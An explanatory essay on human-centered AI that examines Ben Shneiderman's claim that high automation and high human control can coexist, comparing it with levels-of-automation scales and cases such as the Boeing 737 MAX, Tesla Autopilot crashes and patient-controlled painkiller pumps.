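# Human-centered AI and the claim that high automation and high human control can coexist

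## Levels of automation and the trade-off they assume

Human-centered AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence based on the claim that a machine can do more of the work while the person using it keeps as much control as before, or gains some. A phone camera, for example, measures the light, sets the exposure and focuses on a face, all of which photographers once did by hand. The person holding the phone still chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, sees on the screen roughly what the picture will look like, and can delete it if it is no good.

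Many companies and institutes use the phrase "human-centered AI" loosely. The most developed version of the idea comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he urged designers to seek high levels of both human control and automation. He listed cameras, elevators and home appliances among the mature products whose users value the automation and still see themselves as operating the device.

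Shneiderman came to the question from the study of user interfaces. In the early 1980s he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which the user acts on visible objects with quick, reversible steps and sees the result at once. For example, the user can drag a file into a folder, where older interfaces required typing a command from memory. Much of what he asks of AI systems comes from this work, including that they show what is happening, proceed in small steps and let the user undo them.

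The view he argues against grew up elsewhere, among engineers who worked on machines at the bottom of the sea.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In the 1970s human divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and no robot could do their work unaided. Remote-controlled vehicles with mechanical arms were the obvious substitute, but they were clumsy, the water was often too murky for cameras, and signals could arrive late. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person and a computer might divide the job. They were most interested in supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, while the machine makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions.

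A mechanical arm in the same MIT laboratory shows what this meant in practice. To teach it to unscrew a nut, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered a string of commands: grasp, turn by 180 degrees, pull, and if the pull meets resistance, let go and turn again. After that, the operator could run the whole routine with one button. The operator could take back control by pressing a STOP button or tugging the control stick.

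Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a list of ten levels of automation, running from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. In the wording that later became standard, which Shneiderman reprints, the computer offers no assistance at level 1 and suggests one course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human."

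If the operator does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so the step between them matters more in practice than it appears to on the scale. The scale also combines different kinds of measure. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person's consent works, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person finds out later. A system could act without asking and report everything, or always ask and explain nothing, but a single scale requires ranking one above the other.

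Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A warning system in an air traffic control tower might gather radar data and predict a collision almost entirely by itself, while the controller decides what to do and instructs the pilot. Four levels, one for each stage, describe such a system better than a single number does.

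Shneiderman grants that the stages refine the discussion but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. This criticism seems too harsh, because Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate "and to what extent", and there would be little point in asking that if full automation were always the answer. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

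The ladder still spread. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, includes an exhibit of levels of automation "from high to low". The chapter defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out.

### Six levels for cars

Levels of automation are best known in connection with cars. In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a standards body, published a scale of six levels of driving automation, which it has since revised several times.

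| Level | SAE's name | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained steering or speed control | All of the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervising at all times, and taking over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All of the driving, under certain conditions | Taking over when the system asks |
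| 4 | High driving automation | All of the driving, within set limits of place or weather | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All of the driving, wherever a human driver could manage | Nothing |

The last column empties as the one beside it fills, which is the "unnecessary trade-off" Shneiderman criticizes SAE for adopting. But his summary of Level 2 is a little unfair to the standard, because it describes a driver with hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal and leaves out the duty to supervise. Inagaki (2016), comparing the roles of driver and system, listed that duty and a requirement that the system disengage immediately when the driver wants it to. At least on paper, then, a Level 2 system does much of the physical work of driving, and the driver can take all of it back at any moment.

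The levels moved from engineering into government policy when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted them as the standard categories in its voluntary guidance on automated vehicles. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, pointed out that Level 2 was the highest level many US states allowed without formal regulation. At Level 2 the human still counts as the driver, which matters a great deal after a crash. In March 2018 Walter Huang, an engineer, died when his Tesla struck a highway barrier in California. Tesla replied that the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga, who had both studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, thought this placed too little responsibility on the designers. In their view, Level 2 leaves the driver with whatever tasks the engineers could not automate,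 on the assumption that a person can do the resulting job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had attacked that assumption in 1983 under the name "ironies of automation".

They also pointed out that levels under the standard are "assigned, rather than measured". A level reflects what the manufacturer intended the feature to do and doesn't show how the feature performed in a test.

Numbered automation levels are convenient for marketing. By 2021 the industry was using the term "L2+", which is not an SAE level. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021) reported a researcher's objection that the term is meaningless and that the levels are not a race. Auto Innovators (2022), the carmakers' American trade association, wrote to SAE about persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers over how Level 2 differs from higher levels, particularly in what the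 person in the driver's seat is responsible for. In *Towards a human-centric taxonomy of automation types*, researchers at MIT's AgeLab proposed telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding" until someone finds a way to teach them the finer distinctions.

### Description, prescription and the disputed step

A ladder of this kind is close to true by definition as a record of who makes each decision, because the larger the machine's share of the decisions, the smaller the person's. The disputed step is treating the person's share of the decisions as their control over the result. On that assumption, every gain in automation reduces the user's control, and a designer can only choose how much of one to trade for the other. Shneiderman drew this trade-off as a line with human control at one end and computer automation at the other, and admitted that one of his own textbooks had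 repeated it.

The phone camera shows why the claim that more automation means less human control needs an argument. The phone sets the exposure, so the user has given up that decision. But the user wanted a picture, and someone who never learned to set an aperture probably has more say over how it comes out than they would with a manual camera. The trade-off holds for the exposure setting but may not hold for the photograph.

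The levels also make it easy to confuse describing a system with recommending one, because a higher level sounds like a better one. Saying that a car is at Level 2 only describes it, but saying that its maker should work towards Level 4 is a recommendation and needs supporting reasons, for instance that the roads would be safer or that the owner would rather read than drive.

Sheridan never meant the levels of automation as a recommendation. Shneiderman reports that in 2000 Sheridan remarked with some concern that the level descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". By 2018 he was firmer, and Canellas and Haga quote him as saying that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation" and as citing the regulator's categories for cars as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. SAE states that its scale is a classification and imposes no requirements.

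The US military is the best-documented case of the scale being used as a prescription. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the armed services were spending a good deal of time and money on defining autonomy and on plans that used the levels as milestones. It concluded that the levels had been "unproductive" as the basis for such plans.

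The board gave two reasons. The planners had mistaken Sheridan's vocabulary for describing a system's state at a given moment for a series of targets. They had also overlooked research on how missions run. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and the split between person and computer can differ for each and change from minute to minute, so a drone may be at several levels at once. The board found that programs that aimed for a particular level produced designs that coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff to cover the gaps.

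Shneiderman cites this verdict in support of his case. It supports the part about prescription, but gives weaker support against the trade-off itself. The Defense Science Board wanted more autonomy in the field, and complained that the services were neglecting proven functions such as automated take-off and landing. It rejected discrete levels of autonomy and the idea that one level fits a whole vehicle for a whole mission. But it still described autonomy as a continuum, from complete human control of all decisions to wide delegation under high-level supervision, which puts human control and autonomy at opposite ends.

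### What the levels are still good for

Two engineers, Mica Endsley and David Kaber, defended the levels against critics in 2018, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises their replies. They argued that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing the various ways people and machines can share a function. Researchers can also vary the level in an experiment and measure the effects on workload, performance and awareness. The levels need not be fixed. Finally, designers of automated systems have to decide who does what, whether or not they like the terminology.

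The third of those replies is a fairly direct answer to the Defense Science Board. It is illustrated by a safety system in US fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The pilot flies the aircraft nearly all the time, and the system operates near the top of the scale for a few seconds. The National Academies note that it has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

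In Endsley and Kaber's (1999) *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people performed a control task while a computer took over different parts of it. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most while the automation worked, but made recovery harder when it failed. Letting the computer choose among options lowered workload and gave people a better grasp of the situation, but improved results only slightly. Oddly, when person and computer generated options jointly, they did significantly worse than either did alone. General advice to "keep the human involved" does not account for this result, which researchers could find only by dividing the task into separate functions.

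It is less certain how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, two of the sharpest critics, described a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what operators of complex systems do. In the same commentary, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, they said the whole framework was "approaching a crisis". Wickens, who had helped devise the four stages, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others would address some of the doubts about its use in design. Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected it to keep depending mostly on experience, art and trial and error.

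Even researchers who defend the levels of automation now want them to have a smaller role. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) recommended using them in the earliest phase of a project, when designers are working out which divisions of labour are feasible, and using other methods for much of the later work. He also reported Neelam Naikar's point that the levels describe who does what but not who *can* do what. An operator who could take over at any moment but doesn't need to is therefore placed at much the same point on the scale as one who could not. Endsley, in the same exchange, found the levels useful but incomplete, and built a broader model in which the level of automation is one variable among several, including the design of the interface. Shneiderman's proposal is closer to this model than his criticism of the levels might suggest,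 since his two-dimensional chart keeps a scale of automation and adds a separate axis for human control.

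## Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework

In *Human-Centered AI*, a set of lecture slides, Shneiderman (2021) compared two editions of his textbook. In the 1986 edition he wrote of balancing automation and human control, and in the 2016 edition of ensuring human control while increasing automation. The earlier wording implies the trade-off, while the later wording describes two goals that a designer could meet together. The 2020 paper presented these goals as the two axes of a chart, as an alternative to the ladder.

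The horizontal axis runs from low to high computer automation, meaning a machine does work that a person did or could do. The vertical axis runs from low to high human control, meaning a person's power to set what a system does, see what it is doing, and change or stop it. Shneiderman explains both mainly through examples.

On the chart, the old single scale becomes a diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other two corners represent combinations that the old scale left out. Devices in the bottom left have little automation and little user control, while those in the top right have a lot of both.

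| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Elevator, digital camera |
| Low human control | Clock, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

### When each quadrant is the right one

Shneiderman does not want every product to combine high automation with high human control. The usual reason for leaving out human control is speed. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a collision, long before the driver could approve it, and a pacemaker patient could not realistically time each heartbeat by hand. Since nobody can correct such a device while it acts, its makers have to get it right beforehand and then monitor it closely in use.

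The bicycle and the piano belong in the top left because people ride and play for the satisfaction of doing it well. A player piano can perform a sonata without a wrong note, but that doesn't help someone who wants to learn to play it. People who want to master a skill have a reason to leave out automation, even where a machine could do the job better.

The bottom-left quadrant holds simple devices. Once a clock is set, its owner only has to read it. Simple devices can also be terrible. Whoever lays a land mine cannot control whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

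The top right is for tasks that designers understand poorly, or that people carry out in changing circumstances. Nobody can list in advance everything a photographer might want in a picture, so a good camera lets the user correct it. If it focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen. The elevator is an odd example by this test, because an elevator shaft is very predictable. Only the destination varies, and each passenger chooses it.

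The horizontal axis is hard to interpret. If automation means the machine's share of the work, a clock is completely automated, because it does all of the timekeeping. In both an airbag and a land mine, a sensor detects a jolt or a weight and sets off a charge without a person deciding, yet Shneiderman puts them in different columns. He seems to be going partly by how sophisticated the machinery is, which differs from how much human work it replaces.

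### Excessive automation

Shneiderman also marks two danger regions at the extremes of the chart, one for excessive automation and one for excessive human control. A later restatement, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), describes over-automation as high automation with low human control, and over-control as the reverse. Taken literally, these descriptions extend each danger to a whole quadrant, so the airbag would count as over-automated and the piano as over-controlled.

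His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which affected its stability in certain conditions, and added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could compensate by pushing the nose down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the causes for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

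MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software forced the nose down (more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight) while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots. It had also found that one of its test pilots needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines.

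The same Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before and landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. The next crew had the same switches, but took off without knowing they had been used because the captain had not mentioned them in the maintenance log.

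"Excessive automation" is a slightly misleading name for this, because MCAS was a narrow program with one job, and an ordinary autopilot does far more. The crews lacked control because they did not know about the software and had no good way to recognise when it was active, which is a fault on the vertical axis. This reading fits Shneiderman's larger argument quite well, because it means Boeing could have made the aircraft safer by giving pilots more control, without necessarily automating less. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed factors outside the framework, including the pressure to compete with Airbus and the regulator's reliance on Boeing employees for some of its checks.

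The second case is the crash of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver assistance features, when a truck turned left across the road. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the journey from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 of the journey's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

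The driver could have braked at any moment, so he nominally had as much control as in any other car, but the design let him stop paying attention. Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce the road restriction. It checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB called a poor substitute for checking whether a driver is engaged, since people can touch a wheel without looking at the road. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel before a warning and made the steering feature switch itself off for up to an hour after three warnings.

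Shneiderman quotes a remark that this crash showed what can happen when automation is introduced "because we can". The remark comes from a concurring statement by board member Christopher Hart, which the chairman joined, not from the board's findings. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, and said the design of Autopilot contributed to that inattention. So the crash is decent evidence that a driver's formal power to take over does little good if the car lets the driver's attention lapse, but automation was only part of the cause.

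Shneiderman plots cars in general as a path across the chart. Cars of 1980 had modest automation and high human control, the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation and inadequate human control, and his goal for 2040 is cars with high levels of both. He expects makers to reach that goal in small steps, as they did with anti-lock brakes and cruise control, and thinks people will need suitable controls for cases such as snow-covered roads, construction zones and a police officer waving traffic through.

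### Excessive human control and interlocks

People with too much control can also do harm. A train driver can take a curve too fast, for example, and some railways now have systems that prevent it. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks an action in conditions that would make it dangerous. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F. Software can similarly refuse values outside a permitted range. The University of Maryland's *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, Shneiderman's older advice to designers, includes a milder version, which is to grey out menu items that are not appropriate so that nobody can choose them.

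An interlock transfers a decision from a person to a machine, so it increases automation and reduces human control, as the old trade-off predicts. Shneiderman would presumably reply that nobody wants reverse thrust at cruising altitude, and that people lose very little when they lose an option they would never knowingly use. This is right as long as designers can tell which actions are always mistakes. When they guess badly, the interlock becomes a nuisance, as in his example of cars that lock their doors too often.

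A failed sensor is a worse problem than a bad guess because it can turn a guard against excessive human control into excessive automation if the person has no quick way round the guard. MCAS, like an interlock, overrode the pilots based on a sensor reading.

### Four ways to relieve a patient's pain

Patient-controlled analgesia lets hospital patients give themselves small doses of a painkiller, usually an opioid such as morphine, by pressing a button. Shneiderman uses it to show that a single task can have designs in all four quadrants.

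The simplest design is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular times. It has little automation and gives the patient no control. Adding automation alone produces a machine that varies the dose by the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The patient still has little control, and the sensors do not measure the most important information, which is how much pain the patient feels.

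A third design, with high human control and low automation, gives the patient a trigger to control how often doses come and how much arrives in total. The patient could overdose, so an interlock disables the trigger for a lockout period of 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours.

The fourth design keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to set a dose that suits the patient and disease and to prevent an overdose. Patients can find out how the device works and why it limits their medication. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of the pumps at once, deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the records to improve the next model.

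The lockout figures are less exact than they look. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* explains that the lockout is commonly set to 6 minutes because most opioids start to work after about five. Their effect peaks only after 7 to 15 minutes, so a patient can take a second dose before feeling the full effect of the first. In theory a 10-minute lockout is safer, but earlier studies found that the interval made little or no difference.

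The cap on the total matters because the lockout alone can allow too much. In *Artificial intelligent patient-controlled intravenous analgesia improves the outcomes of older patients*, a trial with bowel cancer surgery patients, each press delivered 1.5 ml of a painkiller mixture and the lockout lasted 10 minutes, which would allow six presses an hour. The pump also delivered a steady 1.5 ml an hour and had a limit of 8 ml an hour. If that limit includes the steady flow, it allows only four full presses an hour.

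The patient's control also contributes to safety. As ASRA's *IV Patient Controlled Analgesia* (2019) explains, a patient who takes too much becomes sedated and stops pressing the button. This protection fails if the drug keeps flowing. *Patient controlled analgesia* describes the risk of serious harm as low but measurably higher when patients have less control over the drug, for instance when staff add a continuous background infusion. This is probably the example's best support for Shneiderman, because giving the patient more control makes the treatment safer as well as more agreeable.

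It is less clear that the fourth design gives the patient more control than the third. The patient learns more about the pump, but a machine now chooses the size of the dose, and the new control centre gives power to the staff. Even with an ordinary pump, as ASRA describes it, the physician sets the dose, the lockout and the hourly maximum, and the patient can only press the button. The chart's single axis for human control does not distinguish the patient's control from the physician's.

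A hospital in Singapore has tried something close to the fourth design. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports on 19 women recovering from gynaecological surgery who used a pump that monitored their pulse and blood oxygen. Each successful press delivered 1 mg of morphine. The lockout between doses was initially 7 minutes, and the pump lengthened or shortened it according to how often the patient asked for more and whether her readings were normal. Poor readings paused the pump, and critical ones stopped it until a nurse or doctor had seen the patient.

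All 19 patients were satisfied, and Sng and colleagues observed no significant adverse event. But 14 of the women had at least one pause and 10 had an emergency stop, so their buttons did not work part of the time. The researchers also reported that faulty signals could set off false alerts. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the extra automation made the women safer or only interrupted them more. It does show that a more automated pump may have to take control from the patient when the automation matters most.

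The control centre is more developed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *From Patient-Controlled Analgesia to Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, described wireless pumps that send data to a central server, which staff use to monitor patients and respond to alarms. At their hospital in Xi'an, 16% of 1,612 surgical patients had moderate or severe pain in the last two months with the old pumps, compared with about 1% of 6,191 patients in the first eight months with the new ones. The pumps alone probably don't explain such a large drop, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from other changes in care, such as more attention from staff. The technology is well past the trial stage, though. *Analgesia quality index improves the quality of postoperative pain management* uses the records of 14,747 patients who had remotely monitored pumps at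 a cancer hospital in Nantong between 2014 and 2021.

Wang and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical trials, which found that letting patients control their pain relief with a button worked only about 8% better than conventional methods.

### The Prometheus Principles

Shneiderman offers six interface rules, which he calls the Prometheus Principles, to help designers reach this goal. The rules on continuous display and on rapid, reversible actions come straight from his work on direct manipulation. His detailed description of an elevator shows nearly all six rules in use.

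| Rule | In an elevator |
|---|---|
| Consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise their intent | Every floor has the same up and down buttons, and every car has a button for each floor |
| Continuous visual display of the objects and actions of interest | The panel shows the available floors, and a display shows where the car is |
| Rapid, incremental and reversible actions | One press calls the car and another chooses the floor; a passenger who chose wrongly can press again |
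| Informative feedback for each action | The button lights up when someone presses it |
| Progress indicators | The floor numbers change as the car moves |
| Completion reports | A tone sounds and the doors open on arrival |

Meanwhile, out of passengers' sight, the automation assigns a car to each call, moves empty cars to where people will probably want them, and keeps the doors shut between floors. Firefighters and movers have override controls that ordinary passengers don't, so how much control someone has depends on their role.

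Reversibility is the weakest fit. In many elevators, a passenger can't cancel a floor once the button is lit and has to ride there and back. This does little harm, because the detour takes about a minute. According to the University of Maryland guidance, the rule matters so much in software because people who know they can undo a mistake are less anxious and more willing to explore. A patient can't take back a dose of morphine, however, so a pain pump has to rely on interlocks rather than an undo command like a word processor's. Shneiderman allows for this when he tells designers to consider the consequences and reversibility of mistakes, and he warns that applying the rules usually involves trade-offs and needs careful testing.

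### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

Shneiderman's 2020 paper is subtitled "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy". He argues that sound technical practices make systems reliable, a culture of safety built by managers makes them safe, and independent oversight makes them trustworthy.

The engineering team is responsible for the first of these. In his slides, Shneiderman lists its main tools as audit trails of what a system did, established software engineering workflows, testing, bias checks and explainable interfaces. Managers are responsible for the second, and need ways to monitor failures and near misses so that people fix the design before something worse happens. Oversight comes from outside the company. Shneiderman's 2022 summary suggests that accounting firms could carry out audits, insurers could compensate people for failures, and professional bodies could write voluntary standards, alongside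 government regulation.

These three qualities don't follow from a product's place on the chart. An airbag can be reliable, safe and trustworthy although its user has no control over it, and a camera with excellent controls can come from a company that ignores customer complaints. Shneiderman claims that designing for high control and high automation makes the three qualities more likely. The 737 MAX fits his argument about these qualities better than it fits the chart, because Boeing's engineers let the software act on a single sensor, its managers put the production schedule first, and the outside regulator was too close to the company.

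### Measuring control and automation

Shneiderman acknowledges that the paper has no measure of either axis and calls for research into objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to a range of tasks. Until these exist, placing a product on the chart is a matter of judgement, and the framework's supporters disagree. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell-checker in the bottom left corner, with low automation and low control, but Shneiderman lists spelling correction among his supertools, which are supposed to have a good deal of both.

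Researchers who want to apply the chart have had to define automation and control themselves. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review of classroom systems, treats automation as low if people prepare the information by hand or if the system strictly follows a fixed set of rules. By that definition, a simple thermostat would have low automation, but Shneiderman uses the thermostat to illustrate high automation combined with high control. The review also ties human control closely to the sense of agency, but a user could feel in control without having the power to change anything.

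Shneiderman argues from examples, most of which he presents as good designs in a world with many flawed ones. A few sound examples, such as the elevators and phone cameras he describes, are enough to show that high automation and high human control can coexist, which is his central point. The examples give much less support to his further claim that such designs dramatically increase human performance. Testing that claim would require comparing products that differ in control but are otherwise alike, and the paper contains no experiment.

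Without a measure of human control, the argument also risks becoming circular, because people might judge control by the outcome. They might conclude that a successful product must have given its users plenty of control, or that a crash means they had too little. The Tesla driver had a working brake pedal throughout, and his control looked inadequate because of the outcome. To avoid this circularity, someone would have to rate the control that a new product gives its users before knowing how well it works.

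## What human control means, and whether it is independent of automation

Writers who use the two-dimensional chart disagree about how strong a claim it expresses. Shneiderman's own wording in 2020 was fairly modest. He wrote that high control and high automation together are "possible", and that the goal is "often, but not always" the top right quadrant. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* keeps the word "often". *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), on AI for people who compile specialist vocabularies, makes the compatibility of automation and control a general principle and illustrates it with the smartphone camera. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, attributes to Shneiderman the view that automation and control are "independent dimensions", and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* also describes the two axes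 as independent.

Coexistence, general compatibility and independence are three different claims. Coexistence is the weakest, and means that some systems combine high automation with high human control. General compatibility is stronger, and means that most systems could combine them if designers made the effort. Independence is the strongest, and means that a system's level of automation has no bearing on how much control people have over it.

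Cameras and elevators are enough to prove that high automation and high human control can coexist. They don't prove that the two are compatible in general, because success with some products doesn't show that designers could have succeeded with others. Shneiderman himself exempts devices such as airbags. Testing the general claim would require taking a fair sample of tasks, including difficult ones such as trading on a stock exchange, and counting how many would let people keep control of a highly automated system. Nobody can do that yet, because neither automation nor human control has an agreed measure.

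Shneiderman's chart has examples in all four quadrants, but that doesn't prove that automation and human control are independent. A chart of people's heights and weights would also have people in every quadrant, including short heavy people and tall light ones, even though tall people weigh more on average. Shneiderman could likewise fill his four quadrants even if most highly automated products gave their users very little control.

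Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can coexist doesn't require the two to be independent, and part of his argument contradicts their independence. He says that good automation can give people finer control, as when a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. If automation can increase control, the two are related, though not in the way the old trade-off assumed, where more automation meant less control.

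### Five senses of control

The claims are also hard to test because "control" covers several things that a person can have separately. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a chapter that supports Shneiderman's case for human-centered design, distinguishes the power to set a system's goals, final authority over crucial choices, understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that an investigator can trace to a person. There are still five senses if we combine final authority and intervention as a veto and add steering in the ordinary sense.

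| Sense of control | What it involves | What tends to happen as the machine does more |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Deciding what the system should achieve | Often unchanged, as when an elevator passenger picks the floor |
| Steering | Deciding each step on the way | Falls, almost by definition |
| Vetoing | Stopping or reversing what the system does | Survives on paper, but is useless to someone who notices too late |
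| Understanding | Knowing what the system is doing and why | Falls unless designers work to prevent it |
| Bearing responsibility | Answering for the outcome | Can stay with a person who has lost all the rest |

The Lion Air crew that crashed had a veto but didn't understand the system well enough to use it. Elevator passengers don't know how the system assigns cars to calls, but they don't need to, because they only want to decide the goal.

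Responsibility differs from the other items on the list because it is a burden, not a power. It belongs there because people often justify it by pointing to control. A company that says the driver was in control usually means that the driver should take the blame, but the driver may not have been able to do anything useful.

The old trade-off between automation and human control holds for steering, because the person doesn't decide the steps that the machine decides. For the other senses of control, it depends on the design. But even writers who favour human-centered AI divide final authority along a single scale, where each increase in the machine's authority reduces the person's. Liu and Xu would let AI decide low-risk matters such as basic customer support, have it propose decisions under human supervision for medium-risk ones such as content moderation, and limit it to a supporting role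 in surgery and the use of weapons.

### The camera, one subtask at a time

Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, describes how the work of a digital camera is divided between its user and its algorithms. The user decides the composition, zoom and moment of the shot. The algorithms set the aperture, colour balance and focus, and reduce the effect of shaky hands. The old trade-off between automation and human control holds for each of the algorithms' tasks, as it does for exposure.

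One way to judge a person's control over the picture itself is by the range of intended pictures they can reliably take. A manual camera can take a wider range in principle, but a beginner using one will take many dark or blurred pictures by mistake. Automatic focus and exposure help the beginner get the intended picture more often and leave them free to think about framing and timing. A professional who already sets the aperture well gains much less, and can't take some pictures at all if the camera has no manual setting. The same feature can therefore increase one person's control and reduce another's, which the chart can't show because it gives each product a single position regardless of who uses it.

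An override restores most of the control that a professional loses to automation. A user who touches the screen to choose the focus point takes back one subtask and leaves the rest to the camera. People lose no control to automation they can switch off, provided they know how and have time to do so. Shneiderman relies heavily on this kind of choice, and says that in successful systems people decide how much automated help they want, as drivers do with automatic parking.

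*The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) describes how people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear losing control to machines. The purpose and the fear can both be reasonable, because the user gains control over the result by giving up control over the steps.

Shneiderman must mean more by human control than control over the result. A car that drove itself perfectly, with no steering wheel, would give a blind passenger more control over where they ended up than any ordinary car could. If that were enough, full autonomy would belong in the top right quadrant, and Shneiderman's disagreement with its advocates would largely disappear. He also wants people to be able to correct the machine while it is working, and this is where automation and control are most likely to conflict.

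### Shneiderman's four types of control

Shneiderman's 2022 essay partly clarifies what human control means. He suggests four types, which he calls a starting point: degree of control, shared control, time frames of control, and evolution of control. He gives the camera as an example of shared control, in which people control some features while the computer carries out other tasks.

He replaces the levels of automation with degree of control. He applies it to driving by splitting the job into tasks, and lists five as examples. People mostly choose the route, while the car shows the options. They also choose the speed, which cruise control may hold. Parking can be highly automated, and so can staying in lane in some circumstances, but an emergency vehicle on the road requires full human control because a police officer may be giving hand signals.

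This is a sensible way to design a car, and close to what the Defense Science Board recommended, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Within each task, more automation still means less human control. The car as a whole scores highly on both only because some tasks are automated and others are left to the driver.

Shneiderman acknowledges that some conflicts remain. He considers a car that cannot go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. It would save many lives but also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital. He calls such trade-offs difficult and doesn't say whether he would build such a car.

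Time frames of control do more to explain how high automation and high control can fit together. A machine can have control from moment to moment while people have it over longer periods. In aircraft operations he counts at least four time frames:

| Time frame | Who or what is in control | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Automatic systems | The engines |
| Minutes | Pilots | The aircraft |
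| Hours | Ground controllers and airline managers | Speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan |
| Weeks | Airline managers | Maintenance, using data from the flight recorders |

NASA's Mars rovers work in a similar way. They avoid obstacles and point their own antennas and solar panels, while controllers on the ground choose destinations, handle equipment failures and take advantage of unexpected opportunities. This is very close to the supervisory control that Sheridan and Verplank studied in the 1970s, so the idea Shneiderman's argument relies on most comes from the tradition he is arguing against.

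The aircraft example also shows that several people may share "human control". The pilots have control in only one of the four time frames, and the passengers have it in none. The arrangement also depends on the machine operating only within its own time frame. MCAS did not, because it interfered with the pilots' minute-by-minute control of the 737 MAX.

Evolution of control fits the wider claims least well of the four. Shneiderman's example is the car's automatic transmission. Early versions performed poorly, but engineers refined them over several decades until they generally ran more smoothly and saved more energy than people could. Drivers accepted them, and kept some means of taking over on steep hills or icy roads.

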